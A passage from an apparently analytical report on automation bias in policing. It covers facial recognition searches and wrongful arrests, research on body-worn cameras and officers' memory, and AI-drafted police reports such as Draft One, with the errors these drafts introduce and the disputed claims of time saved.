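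In these experiments, people working with the algorithm did not beat the algorithm alone. That is a good reason to count an operator's approval as a weak safeguard when the operator already knows whom the software has ranked first. The results don't show that police should remove the human reviewer. Most participants were not police officers, and in the experiments by Carragher and Hancock they judged single pairs of faces rather than lists. Participants had only the faces to go on, while an investigator can ask where the suspect was. A person and the software can also do better together when they judge separately and someone combines their ratings, as Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found with forensic examiners in 2018.

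### How a line-up can give false corroboration

Investigators often show a witness the face from the search, in a line-up or a set of photographs. The witness's choice rests on the same resemblance that the software found, even though it feels like independent evidence. The other people in the line-up are usually chosen to fit a general description such as "white man, about 40, short hair", so an innocent suspect may easily look more like the culprit than any of them.

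The value of an identification depends on how likely the witness would be to pick an innocent suspect:

odds after = odds before × (chance of picking the culprit ÷ chance of picking this suspect if innocent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time, an innocent suspect found through a car registration 5% of the time, and an innocent suspect found through a face search 40% of the time. Suppose also that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent before the witness picked him. If police found him through a car registration, the identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 12 and raises the probability to about 92%. If they found him through a face search, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 60%. The witness may be equally sincere and confident in both cases.

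The New York Times reported that police in New York arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after a face search produced his picture and a woman picked it from a set of photographs. The man she had described was about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and phone records placed Williams about 12 miles from the scene. Because the search had not used his height, it was a better test of the match than her choice of photograph.

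The person treated as a witness may not have seen the crime. In an earlier Detroit case, a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video picked out the wrong man. The software had used the same footage, so the contractor's identification added almost nothing to the search.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, published a report on how forces use retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the official name for a facial recognition search after a crime. Bot Mutiny's account quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Police use intelligence to decide what to investigate next, while evidence can help to justify an arrest or prove a case. The inspectors also found that some investigators made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small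 number of cases, investigators relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

These findings describe two problems. An officer who believes that a match is evidence has misunderstood the rules, and a clear instruction might correct that. Acting on a match without corroboration, despite knowing that it is needed, is closer to automation bias. The arresting officer in the Reno lawsuit mentioned earlier seems to have done this, so a short course on the meaning of "intelligence" would have taught that officer nothing new.

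The inspectors wrote "some" and "a small number" rather than giving a rate, but there are enough searches for even rare mistakes to matter. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspection for a total of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. That is consistent with the Home Office's monthly figure and about 15% more than the 252,798 searches that POST gives for 2024. CaraComp adds that 74% returned at least one possible match, which would be about 216,000 lists for operators to assess. If operators wrongly passed on a face from one list in a thousand, investigators would receive more than 200 innocent suspects a year.

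Earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and not to close any investigation before checking its images against the national database and other relevant databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Both positions are reasonable. A search takes little effort and may identify a burglar whom police would not otherwise have found.

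They are harder to combine in practice, however. Officers usually close an investigation because they have run out of leads, so cases near closure tend to have the least other information to check a match against. Officers may also feel the most pressure to accept a match in these cases, because rejecting it means closing the case. A force that follows the 2025 recommendation therefore needs to do more to corroborate its matches, and the 2026 findings suggest that some investigators were already doing too little.

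### Arrests in Jacksonville Beach and Fargo

American cases show in more detail how a possible match leads to an arrest. In 2023 a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Face recognition software matched an image of the man to a photograph of a Florida resident named Dillon. Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, reported that the software rated the match at 93% and that witnesses then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but the match was the key evidence police used against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and Dillon joined a lawsuit by the ACLU in June 2026.

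Each step made the next one look safer. A similarity score of 93% measures only how alike two images are, but it can be mistaken for a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit. The line-up then seemed to confirm the score, for the reasons in the example above. Nearly all the evidence against Dillon came from a single resemblance that the police had counted more than once, but when he gave his alibi, it seemed to be his word against a computer match and several witnesses. Phone or bank records could have settled whether the alibi was true. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the local failure as treating candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States, when they were only leads.

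Police arrested Angela Lipps for the Fargo bank fraud, mentioned earlier, without a line-up. In spring 2025 a woman used a false military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the area. According to the local broadcaster WDAY, a face search suggested Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A detective compared the bank's pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs, and wrote that her features, build and hair appeared to match. Officers arrested Lipps at home in July, and she spent months in a Tennessee jail before they moved her to North Dakota.

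Her lawyer then obtained the bank records that proved her alibi. Prosecutors dropped the case, and she went free on Christmas Eve after almost six months in custody. The detective had done the kind of visual check that the British procedure requires, and may have done it carefully. But the check repeated the software's comparison with more photographs of the same woman. A flight, a hotel booking or a card payment in North Dakota would have been independent evidence.

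CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition, but the practice behind them is more common than that total suggests. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but requiring such evidence would have protected those who were not.

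### Crimes solved and the missing error rate

Police can point to benefits from these searches. *Police use of facial recognition* reports that searches in South Wales identified suspects within minutes instead of about 14 days, and describes an attack that police solved this way. The New York Police Department reported 9,850 search requests in 2019, which produced 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murders and 386 robberies. At least some of those cases would probably have stalled without a possible match, although a match alone does not solve a crime.

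Results vary a lot between forces. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of Police Scotland's searches produced no match or intelligence lead. Poor image quality is one likely reason, as Computer Weekly reports that many Scottish custody images are unsuitable for searching. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, lists Cheshire's use of searches against theft and similar crimes as "Untested" in its *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime*.

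According to the British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. That figure covers all uses of the technology, including live cameras, so it doesn't measure what searches of stored photographs achieve. It also doesn't show how many of those people officers would have caught anyway. A detective who already suspects a known shoplifter may run a search to confirm the suspicion, and the force may then credit the arrest to the software.

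A fair comparison of benefits and harms would need the following figure:

wrongful-arrest rate = wrongful arrests after a search ÷ all arrests after a search

Neither number is available. For the lower one, a force would have to log each search and record which arrests followed. The number of searches is a poor substitute because most lead to no arrest. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, found that forces complied less well with data protection rules for stored-image searches than for live cameras and needed clearer records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

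By November 2025 British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". A suspect who never learns about the search has no reason to complain about it. Prosecutors may also drop a weak case without establishing whether the software identified the wrong person.

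The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Dillon was 300 miles away, Lipps was in another state, and phone records cleared Williams. An innocent man who lives two streets from the shop and spent the evening alone would have no such proof. He might plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, and his arrest would then count as a success in the records. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would therefore give a reassuringly low but almost meaningless rate.

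A force could get a better estimate by following a random sample of past searches to their outcomes. Investigators who did not know the software's ranking could then reassess the evidence in every case that ended in an arrest. They would need the probe image, the full candidate list, the operator's decision and a note of any corroboration the original investigator found before the arrest.

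## Body-worn cameras, memory and the reading of footage

A body-worn camera records sound and whatever is in front of an officer's chest from when the officer switches it on until they switch it off. Unlike a face search, which gives a detective a name to accept or reject, it gives no advice, but people can still rely too much on the recording at several points between the incident and the trial.

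The term "automation bias" fits only some of these mistakes. An officer who skips a witness statement because the camera was running shows automation bias, since the recording has replaced the search for other evidence. A juror who watches the footage closely and draws the wrong conclusion about something outside the frame is instead placing too much confidence in the recording, and watching more carefully may not help.

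### What the recording leaves out

British officers record particular incidents rather than whole shifts, so they decide when each recording begins. Rowe, Pearson and Turner, in *Body-Worn Cameras and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, describe what this can leave out. They sat with a panel of community members who review footage for an English police force, and watched a recording of an officer searching a man on a dark street. The officer said he had smelt cannabis. Panel members could hear that the officer was polite and gave the information the law requires, and they confirmed on their forms that he had acted appropriately.

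But the events leading up to the search happened before the recording began, the officer was out of shot, and no camera can record a smell. The panel could judge how he conducted the search but not whether he had good reason for it.

Officers also know when they are on camera. A researcher asked one officer how he would write up a traffic stop, and he smiled, pointed to the running camera and cited traffic regulations. Later, off camera, he said that the condition of the vehicle and the driver's age had also played a part. The regulations gave him valid grounds, so nothing on the recording was false, but a supervisor who watched it would have learned only some of his reasons.

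### Whether a camera weakens an officer's memory

People sometimes remember less about things they have recorded. Blaskovits, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *Misplacing Memory*, describe Henkel's finding that people remembered museum objects less well if they had photographed them. One possible reason is cognitive offloading, which means relying on a device to store information instead of remembering it. Another is that using a camera is distracting. Soares and Storm found that people's memory also suffered when they photographed paintings with Snapchat, an app that soon deletes the pictures. They could not have expected to see the pictures later, which favours distraction as the explanation. A body-worn camera should distract its wearer less, because it needs no attention once it is running.

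Blaskovits and colleagues tested for offloading with 50 Canadian officers, who answered a staged domestic call that ended with a man shooting at them. The researchers gave 26 of the officers a camera and promised that they could watch the footage before writing their reports, but afterwards pretended that the footage had failed. The other 24 officers had no camera. The stress of the scenario raised the officers' heart rates from about 70 beats per minute at rest to an average peak of 149.

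Officers with cameras reported 93 details on average and those without reported 89, and about 88% of the details were correct in both groups. The experiment therefore found no sign of offloading, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 fewer details to 23 more for the officers with cameras.

These officers also worked for a force that did not issue cameras, so they had not had time to become dependent on them. A shooting is unusually memorable, and they wrote their reports soon after it. An officer who has worn a camera for three years and is taking details of a stolen bicycle might behave differently.

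### Watching the footage before writing a statement

Footage can correct an officer's memory, but it can also make the officer's statement more like the footage. In *Law and (rec)order*, Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020) tested both effects with 97 students, who played police officers and watched a two-minute theft in a bar through a virtual reality headset. A simulated camera on each student's chest recorded the scene.

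A week later, about half of the students wrote a statement. Some students then watched their own footage, while others watched a nature documentary. Finally, students who had already written a statement could revise it, and the rest wrote one.

In their final statements, students who watched their footage gave about 45 correct details and one wrong one, compared with about 29 correct and three wrong for those who watched the documentary. Writing a statement first made no significant difference to these results.

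The footage also led students to leave out some things they had seen. Their heads pointed an average of 38 degrees away from their chests, and the camera covered only 60 degrees, or 30 on each side. Off-camera details made up 4% of the correct details reported by students who watched their footage, and 8% of those reported by students who did not. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because students who watched their footage reported more details overall. The percentages work out at roughly two off-camera details per student in both groups.

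Students who revised an earlier statement provide clearer evidence. Those who watched their footage deleted an average of 2.3 correct details, while those who watched the documentary deleted almost none. Adams and colleagues found that the camera had missed the deleted details. The students who watched their footage also added an average of 10.5 correct details, far more than they deleted.

However, the deleted details may matter more than the added ones. A court can see what is on the recording even if the officer does not mention it, but the officer's account may be the only record of a detail from outside the frame.

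The students may have deleted details they still remembered. They had been told not to guess, and may have thought it safer to leave out anything they couldn't find on the video. The experiment measured what they were willing to put in a statement, which is also what a court receives.

Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, in *Researchers allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report*, describe an experiment in which about 100 Dutch police officers, working in pairs, arrested a somewhat aggressive suspect in a training exercise. When officers wrote a report and then revised it after watching the footage, the revised reports were more accurate and complete than the first versions. This comparison shows that watching helped, but not that writing first produces a better final report than watching first.

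### The case for and against viewing first

Most large American police departments let officers watch their footage without restriction, according to a review of fifty departments that Adams and colleagues cite. An officer in a struggle cannot notice everything and may misremember some of what happened. McCarty, in *Watching video evidence before providing a use of force statement*, cites research in which video and other cues improved officers' memory of stressful events.

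Officers also have reason to fear a mismatch between their reports and the footage. Anderson et al. (2025) found that inconsistencies made people trust officers less and consider their accounts less accurate, even though honest people often misremember events. An officer who watches the footage before writing the report can avoid most of these inconsistencies.

The main argument for having officers write their statements before watching the footage is that, after a use of force, investigators need to know what the officer saw and believed at the time, which may differ from what the camera recorded. Pezdek (2023), in a presentation on the San Francisco Police Department's website, argued that taking the officer's account first preserves this perspective and makes a court more likely to admit the account. In 2016 the body that then handled serious police complaints in England and Wales warned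 that officers who watched first might write a commentary on the footage instead of recording their own perceptions.

An experiment reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Viewing Body-Worn Camera Video Footage* (Hengerer, 2018) gives this concern some support. People played a shooting game that simulated police use of force. Watching a video of their own play influenced their memory of their state of mind but not their memory of events. The finding comes from a short conference abstract about a video game, so it is only weak evidence about real shootings. If it does hold for them, footage may most easily change officers' memory of their state of mind, which is the part that matters most to an investigation.

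Watching the footage before writing a report also makes it easier to lie. An officer who knows that the camera missed a punch can leave it out of the report. For honest officers, seeing some details again can make others harder to recall. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo give the example of an officer who sees one of two getaway cars on the footage, describes it carefully and forgets to mention the other.

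The evidence favours a compromise in which officers write a first statement, watch the footage and then add to or correct their account. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo recommend that officers keep the first version and mark each change with the timestamp of the footage that prompted it. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* proposes a similar procedure, and Farber (2024), in *Write Before You Watch*, makes the legal case for writing first.

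Forces need to keep the statement an officer writes before watching the footage. In the virtual reality experiment, students who wrote first still deleted true details later, so a force that kept only the final statement would lose them. Writing first also exposes honest mistakes that watching first would have hidden. Anderson et al. found that people preferred officers to write before watching, yet the same people trusted officers less when the two accounts differed. Courts would need to explain to jurors that some differences are normal.

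### How footage corrects false accounts

Footage can show that a written account is wrong even when nobody has lied. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo give the example of an officer who reports that a suspect did not put his hands up, when the video clearly shows he did. Stress and expectation can produce such a false memory. Without the recording, a court might have to choose between the officer's word and the suspect's.

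The same footage can help an officer who faces a false complaint, and officers told Rowe and colleagues that they valued cameras for this reason. Footage can also help prosecutors, who otherwise depend heavily on police reports. The Cato Institute's *Learning About Police Bias* explains that prosecutors who accept those reports at face value may pass on an officer's prejudice. Prosecutors who watch the footage can check the report against it.

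Results in court are less consistent. In a trial of cameras in Essex, domestic abuse incidents were more likely to lead to a criminal charge when officers wore them, but guilty pleas and convictions did not increase. *Body-worn cameras and unintended consequences* (L'Hoiry, Santorso and Harrison, 2023) reviews other studies in which footage was associated with more convictions, and some that found no difference. Convictions are an incomplete measure of the benefit, because footage that clears an innocent person is just as useful. Evidence on whether cameras change officers' use of force or the number of complaints is also mixed.

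### How camera position affects judgement

Video is persuasive partly because viewers feel they are seeing the event for themselves. *Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Stoughton, 2018) describes a popular belief that video is inherently superior to other evidence. In 2007 the US Supreme Court put dashboard camera footage of a car chase online to support its ruling on an officer's use of force, and let the video "speak for itself".

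A body-worn camera shows the person facing the officer but often very little of the officer. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, examined 393 police videos on YouTube. On average, the officer was visible 37% of the time in body camera videos and 54% of the time in dashboard camera videos.

The researchers then tested whether this affected how deliberate an officer's actions seemed. In the first of eight experiments, 250 people watched silent footage of two police shootings and of an officer breaking a car window. They rated how intentional each action was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.1 for body camera footage and 5.6 for dashboard camera footage. People who saw the body camera footage also blamed the officers less.

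Ratings depended much more on how much of the officer's body was on screen than on whether viewers were asked to imagine themselves in the officer's position or told that the officer had harmed an innocent person. Neither of these significantly changed the ratings, which is evidence against the explanation that viewers adopted the officer's point of view and made excuses for the officer. In a later experiment, actors did obviously deliberate things, such as kicking over a bin. Ratings averaged 5.0 when the body camera hid the actor's arms and feet, but about 6.4 when it showed them or when a separate camera showed the whole actor.

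That experiment is particularly useful because the actions were known to be deliberate, so the view that hid the actor led people further from the truth. In the police videos, the correct rating was unknown, and the dashboard camera may have made the officers seem more deliberate than they were. Adding the wearer's name and photograph to the body camera footage did not remove the effect, so a caption would probably not solve the problem.

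In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois read a real police report. An officer had knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic, and the startled driver had accelerated and crashed. Some participants also watched footage. All participants then decided, for each of four charges, whether to indict the officer, which would send the case to trial.

| Response | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
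|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of intent | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Indict for battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Indict for aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |
| Indict for official misconduct | 79% | 65% | 79% |

The differences for official misconduct could be due to chance. For the other three charges, people who saw body camera footage were the least likely to indict. Those who read only the report were the most likely, even though they rated the officer's actions as the least intentional. Turner and colleagues did not expect this result and could only suggest that readers had imagined something different from what the video showed. If readers had imagined something worse, the footage may have corrected them. The difference between responses to the two cameras is better evidence of an effect of perspective, since both showed the same incident.

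Automation bias is a poor description of this effect. The viewers failed to allow for the camera's position, but they had not stopped looking for evidence and may have studied the video closely.

### What viewers bring to the video

Viewers' beliefs about the police also affect how they judge an incident. Turner and colleagues cite a study of mock jurors whose attitudes to the police influenced their judgement of an officer whether or not they watched the footage. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo describe another study, in which police recruits and university students watched the same video of a police shooting and reached very different conclusions about whether it was justified.

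A written report can change what people remember seeing. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) studied people who read an officer's report and watched body camera footage that did not match it. According to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, false police reports and personal biases could lead viewers to remember things the video had not shown. These viewers gave the report too much weight relative to the recording. A supervisor who reads the report before watching may therefore be less likely to notice a false statement in it.

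People may also fail to recognise their own bias. Jones et al. (2018) found that people tended to consider themselves more objective than others, so watching the footage again might not settle a disagreement between two viewers. Some footage would be inconclusive even to an unbiased viewer. New York police shot and killed Miguel Richards in 2017 and reported that he had a knife and a gun, but Anderson et al. describe the released footage as ambiguous.

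### Two field studies of British police

Experiments show how people respond to a particular video, but not what happens to footage in an ordinary police station. Two studies of English forces come closer to showing this. Rowe and colleagues observed more than 55 officers and collected over 1,200 hours of material in a large urban force. L'Hoiry and colleagues studied a force in the north of England between 2018 and 2020. They went on eight ride-alongs, surveyed 800 officers, of whom 123 replied, and interviewed ten officers and staff.

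L'Hoiry's team saw officers fail to switch on their cameras several times, apparently because they forgot. Rowe's team saw the review panel approve a search whose grounds it could not check. They also watched an officer write a statement two months after an arrest, using a colleague's footage.

Much of the other evidence is officers' own accounts. In L'Hoiry's study, some complained that colleagues had stopped taking statements because they thought the footage was enough. One interviewee said that officers with cameras had begun to question vulnerable witnesses too extensively without the right training. If a child's later account differed from the first recording, the case could suffer in court. These complaints may be accurate, but the researchers did not count missing statements or compare interviews from before and after the force introduced cameras.

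Officers in both studies also believed that people gave them less information on camera. In Rowe's study, one officer switched on his camera and announced that he was "going to be a robot for the next three minutes". However, *Do body worn cameras reduce eyewitness cooperation with police* reports an experiment that found no evidence that cameras discouraged eyewitnesses from cooperating. Both findings may be right, because an eyewitness to a crime has less to fear from a recording than someone who quietly passes on information about a gang.

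L'Hoiry and colleagues acknowledge that officers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. Most participants still supported cameras. Some of their complaints came from poor computer systems and a lack of staff, which a force could fix without giving up the cameras.

### When footage is missing

Some officers told L'Hoiry's team that prosecutors no longer accepted a statement without video. For example, an officer's written record of a passer-by's comment outside a crime scene used to be good enough, but prosecutors now expected footage of it. In *Painting the Narrative*, an American study by Newell and Koen (2023), one officer lamented that an officer's "word means nothing anymore" without video.

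A prosecutor who rejects a sound statement only because no camera recorded the event comes close to automation bias, because they are relying on the lack of a recording instead of assessing the evidence. But neither study shows how often prosecutors do this. L'Hoiry's team did not interview prosecutors, who may have had good reasons to ask for a recording that should exist.

Missing footage can be a sign of misconduct, but its significance depends on how often honest officers fail to record:

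odds of misconduct after = odds before × (chance of no footage if there was misconduct ÷ chance of no footage if there was not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of complaints involve real misconduct and that footage is missing in 30% of those cases. Missing footage then raises the probability of misconduct from 2% to about 6% if honest officers lack footage 10% of the time, and to about 38% if they lack it only 1% of the time. The ACLU has recommended a presumption against an officer who fails to record an encounter that leads to a complaint. That rule would be fairer in a force where officers rarely forget their cameras than in the one that L'Hoiry's team observed.

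### When nobody watches the footage

A recording may exist but be unavailable when someone needs it. Officers in L'Hoiry's study said staff had to remove private information from footage before it could go to prosecutors, which usually took three or four months and once took eight. One officer said a ten-minute clip could take "hours and hours" and that cases had been lost because of delays. During a ride-along, officers said they often left work on footage until last because they still had all their other duties.

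The delays gave officers a reason not to mention footage. One interviewee described the temptation to seek a charging decision without telling prosecutors that a recording existed, although officers said they had never done so. If an officer did this, prosecutors could charge someone based on a statement that the unseen footage contradicted.

Other recordings may be deleted before anyone watches them. In the force that Rowe's team studied, officers marked a clip "not evidential" if they did not expect to need it for a case or complaint. The Metropolitan Police's stated practice has been to delete footage after 30 days unless an investigation or complaint requires it. There are good privacy reasons for this, but an officer who takes no notes because the camera is running may later have neither notes nor footage.

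### Cameras and the loss of police skills

Cameras take over some basic patrol tasks, such as close observation, note-taking and writing down exactly what a witness said. They can do parts of this work better than a person, but officers who rarely practise these skills may lose them. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh considers this deskilling a major result of automating police work. Kelly Gates, who studies media and surveillance, instead emphasises the new skills that officers need to sort and interpret video. Both could be right, because editing footage gives an officer little practice in noticing things on the street.

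There is little direct evidence that cameras have caused deskilling. The officers who told L'Hoiry's team about missing statements may have been describing laziness, poor training or a misunderstanding of the rules. Other studies found that officers wrote better reports after cameras arrived, partly because they expected supervisors or defence lawyers to compare the reports with the footage. The Canadian experiment can't show whether cameras cause deskilling, because its officers had not spent years working with them. Software that drafts reports from camera audio could further reduce officers' practice in writing them.

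Rowe's team saw an officer writing a late statement, in a case that illustrates why notes still matter. A colleague had arrested a man who then racially abused him, and the colleague's camera clearly recorded the word used. The officer did not have to write a statement at the time, but prosecutors asked for one two months later, so he used the footage to refresh his memory. The researchers wondered whether he had heard the word himself and where he had been standing. A short note made on the day of the arrest could have answered both questions, but a statement based on the footage might only repeat what the camera recorded.

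## Reports and transcripts written by software

Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. The report can affect whether someone is jailed before trial and what plea bargain they receive. Officers used to write these reports from notes and memory, sometimes after watching camera footage. Software can now write the first draft from the camera's recording, and the officer then checks it.

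### From the recording to the signature

The best-studied product is Draft One, made by the body-worn camera company Axon. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked when tested. Speech recognition software converted the camera's audio into a transcript, and the officer added a few facts, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. A large language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, then turned these into a narrative with a standard structure, covering the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion. The officer filled in missing details, edited the draft and signed to confirm that it was accurate.

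Draft One worked from the transcript, not the video, so officers in the test learned to describe aloud what they saw and did. A draft could mention a knife if an officer said "he's got a knife", but it probably wouldn't mention that the officer silently stepped back. Relying on the transcript also gave the officer's running commentary a lot of influence over the draft. If the transcript included "stop resisting", the model couldn't check the video to see whether anyone was resisting.

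Other products have the officer type in the facts or answer spoken questions, and some also analyse the video, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system, designed to cope with faulty transcripts, that 326 police agencies were trying out.

### Errors an officer can catch from memory

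The speech recognition software may mishear a word or attribute it to the wrong person, and the language model may then add a detail that nobody mentioned. The transcript also leaves out anything that made no sound. The table gives a rough judgement of which of these errors an officer could catch soon after the incident, based on how the software works rather than on tests.

| Error in the draft | Could the officer catch it from memory? | Would the recording reveal it? |
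|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | If it changes the meaning of something they remember | Yes, if the speech is clear |
| Words attributed to the wrong person | Usually, but less often in a noisy crowd | Often, especially with the pictures |
| Invented but plausible detail | Only if they know what really happened | Sometimes, if the camera covered that moment |
| Events in the wrong order | Usually, but less often in a fast struggle | Yes |
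| Something seen but never mentioned | Only if they remember it without a prompt | Only if it was in the picture |

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) measured several of these errors in 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. It tested experimental systems rather than products that police use. The four systems that processed audio made between 5.7 and 13.7 errors per 100 words. At the lowest rate, a transcript of a ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute would contain about 85 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but omitting "not" could turn a denial into an admission.

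The systems also failed to identify the speaker's role (officer, member of the public or someone else) correctly in 28% to 48% of utterances, including those they missed completely. In a crowd, a system could attribute a bystander's threat to the suspect even if it transcribed every word correctly.

The same systems listed events such as searches and arrests, and between 14% and 30% of the listed events lacked clear support in the recording. That range includes partly correct, uncertain and duplicate events as well as invented ones. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents, which may be harder to process than a routine call. But all the systems did worst on recordings full of shouting, which often show the kind of incident that leads to a trial.

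Invented details are hard to notice when they sound reasonable. In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, described by the Federation of American Scientists, researchers told a program that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility. They gave no reason, but the program wrote that the victim had refused to go. A juror might take a refusal as a sign that the injuries were minor. An officer could correct the report from memory only if they knew why the victim had not gone.

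A memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, gives a real example of an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The prosecutors warned that an officer who swears that such a report is accurate "will be proven wrong". Even if the error has no bearing on the case, defence lawyers can raise it whenever that officer testifies. A film playing in the background reportedly led to a Utah draft in which an officer turned into a frog, but that error was easy to correct.

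The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. The Federation of American Scientists does not say what share they missed. The test was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. They presumably had no memory of the incidents, so officers checking their own cases might do better.

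Officers would need to review software-written drafts very thoroughly to catch every error. If a draft contains five errors and the officer has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the officer will catch all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). About two in three such reports would still contain at least one error when signed.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

Someone who reads a transcript before replaying the recording to check it may hear what they expect to hear. Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetics researcher, and her colleagues demonstrated a similar effect in 2011 with an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. Some people believed that an indistinct part of the call contained a confession. Listeners did not hear the confession on their own, but some did after the researchers suggested the words.

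The experiment did not use an automatic transcript, but software that guesses at a mumbled phrase also suggests words to the listener. The transcript may not show that the audio was unclear. An officer who replays the phrase and hears the suggested words may believe they have confirmed the transcript.

Having someone write down what they hear before they see the software's transcript would be safer. A second listener who has already read the transcript is a much weaker check, for the same reason that a second person comparing two similar faces adds little to a facial recognition match.

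### How a draft may affect memory

An officer who reads a draft instead of writing one may remember the incident less well. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams argues that writing is a way of thinking. He says a sergeant who wrote one report and only read another would be more likely to remember the first a year later. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, makes a similar argument and worries about an officer telling a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that."

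These are expert opinions rather than results from an experiment with police drafts. They are plausible because writing a report makes an officer recall the events and put them in order. But some officers already fill in templates for common incidents, so they may lose less practice at recalling events than this argument suggests.

The draft could also change what the officer remembers. As described earlier, false police reports have led people to remember things that a video did not show, and students who watched their own footage deleted true details that the camera had missed. Neither experiment used an AI draft, but a draft could have both effects, because it can suggest a false detail and its fluency can make a missing detail seem unimportant.

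Suppose an officer sees a man reach towards his waistband but does not mention it aloud. The software's draft leaves it out, and the officer, reading a clear account at the end of a long shift, signs it. A year later, the officer rereads the report before testifying. They may have forgotten the movement by then, and nothing in the report would remind them of it.

Adams does not think police should avoid these tools altogether. He suggests that officers begin with their own notes, outline or spoken account, let the software improve the writing, and then edit every sentence. This would preserve some of the officer's own recollection but also take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

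### Claims about time saved

Supporters argue that officers spend too much time typing when many forces are short of staff. In a promotional article by Axon (2025), an officer in Lafayette, Indiana, describes a report that would have taken 25 to 30 minutes to write and says the software produced a narrative in seconds. Officers in Campbell, California, estimated that they had saved about 50 hours in their first month using the software, according to the broadcaster KQED. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it.

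Axon also advertised a testimonial from Fort Collins that put the time saving at 82%, but the averages of eight and 23 minutes imply about 65%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams doubted the higher figure because it came from officers' own estimates. The averages aren't a controlled comparison either, because officers may have used the software mainly for simpler incidents.

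Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, the software made no statistically significant difference to the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it.

The main result was an estimated saving of 30 minutes, but it was very imprecise, apparently because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The control group averaged 111 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out a saving of 82%. A second, much more informative analysis used a logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of extremely long times. It estimated a saving of about 2%, with an interval from roughly 20% less time to 20% more. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

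The software may still have helped officers write the narrative faster. The measured time included entering data about every person and piece of property, which Draft One did not do. Officers may also have spent the time they saved checking the draft, but the trial measured only how long reports took.

About half of the officers who used the tool said it had saved them time. Adams treats this as a mistaken belief, but some officers could have saved time while others lost it, leaving an average effect near zero. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after a three-month trial. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved, according to the digital rights group EFF.

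Very large time savings would leave officers little time to check the draft. If a report normally takes 30 minutes, an 82% saving leaves less than six minutes for the whole task, too little to replay a 20-minute recording. An officer could check the draft against memory in that time, but memory is least reliable for exact words and small details.

### Whether the reports are better

A transcript can preserve exact words that an officer would forget, so software might produce fuller reports even if it saves no time. Axon's own study found that Draft One reports had better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness and objectivity.

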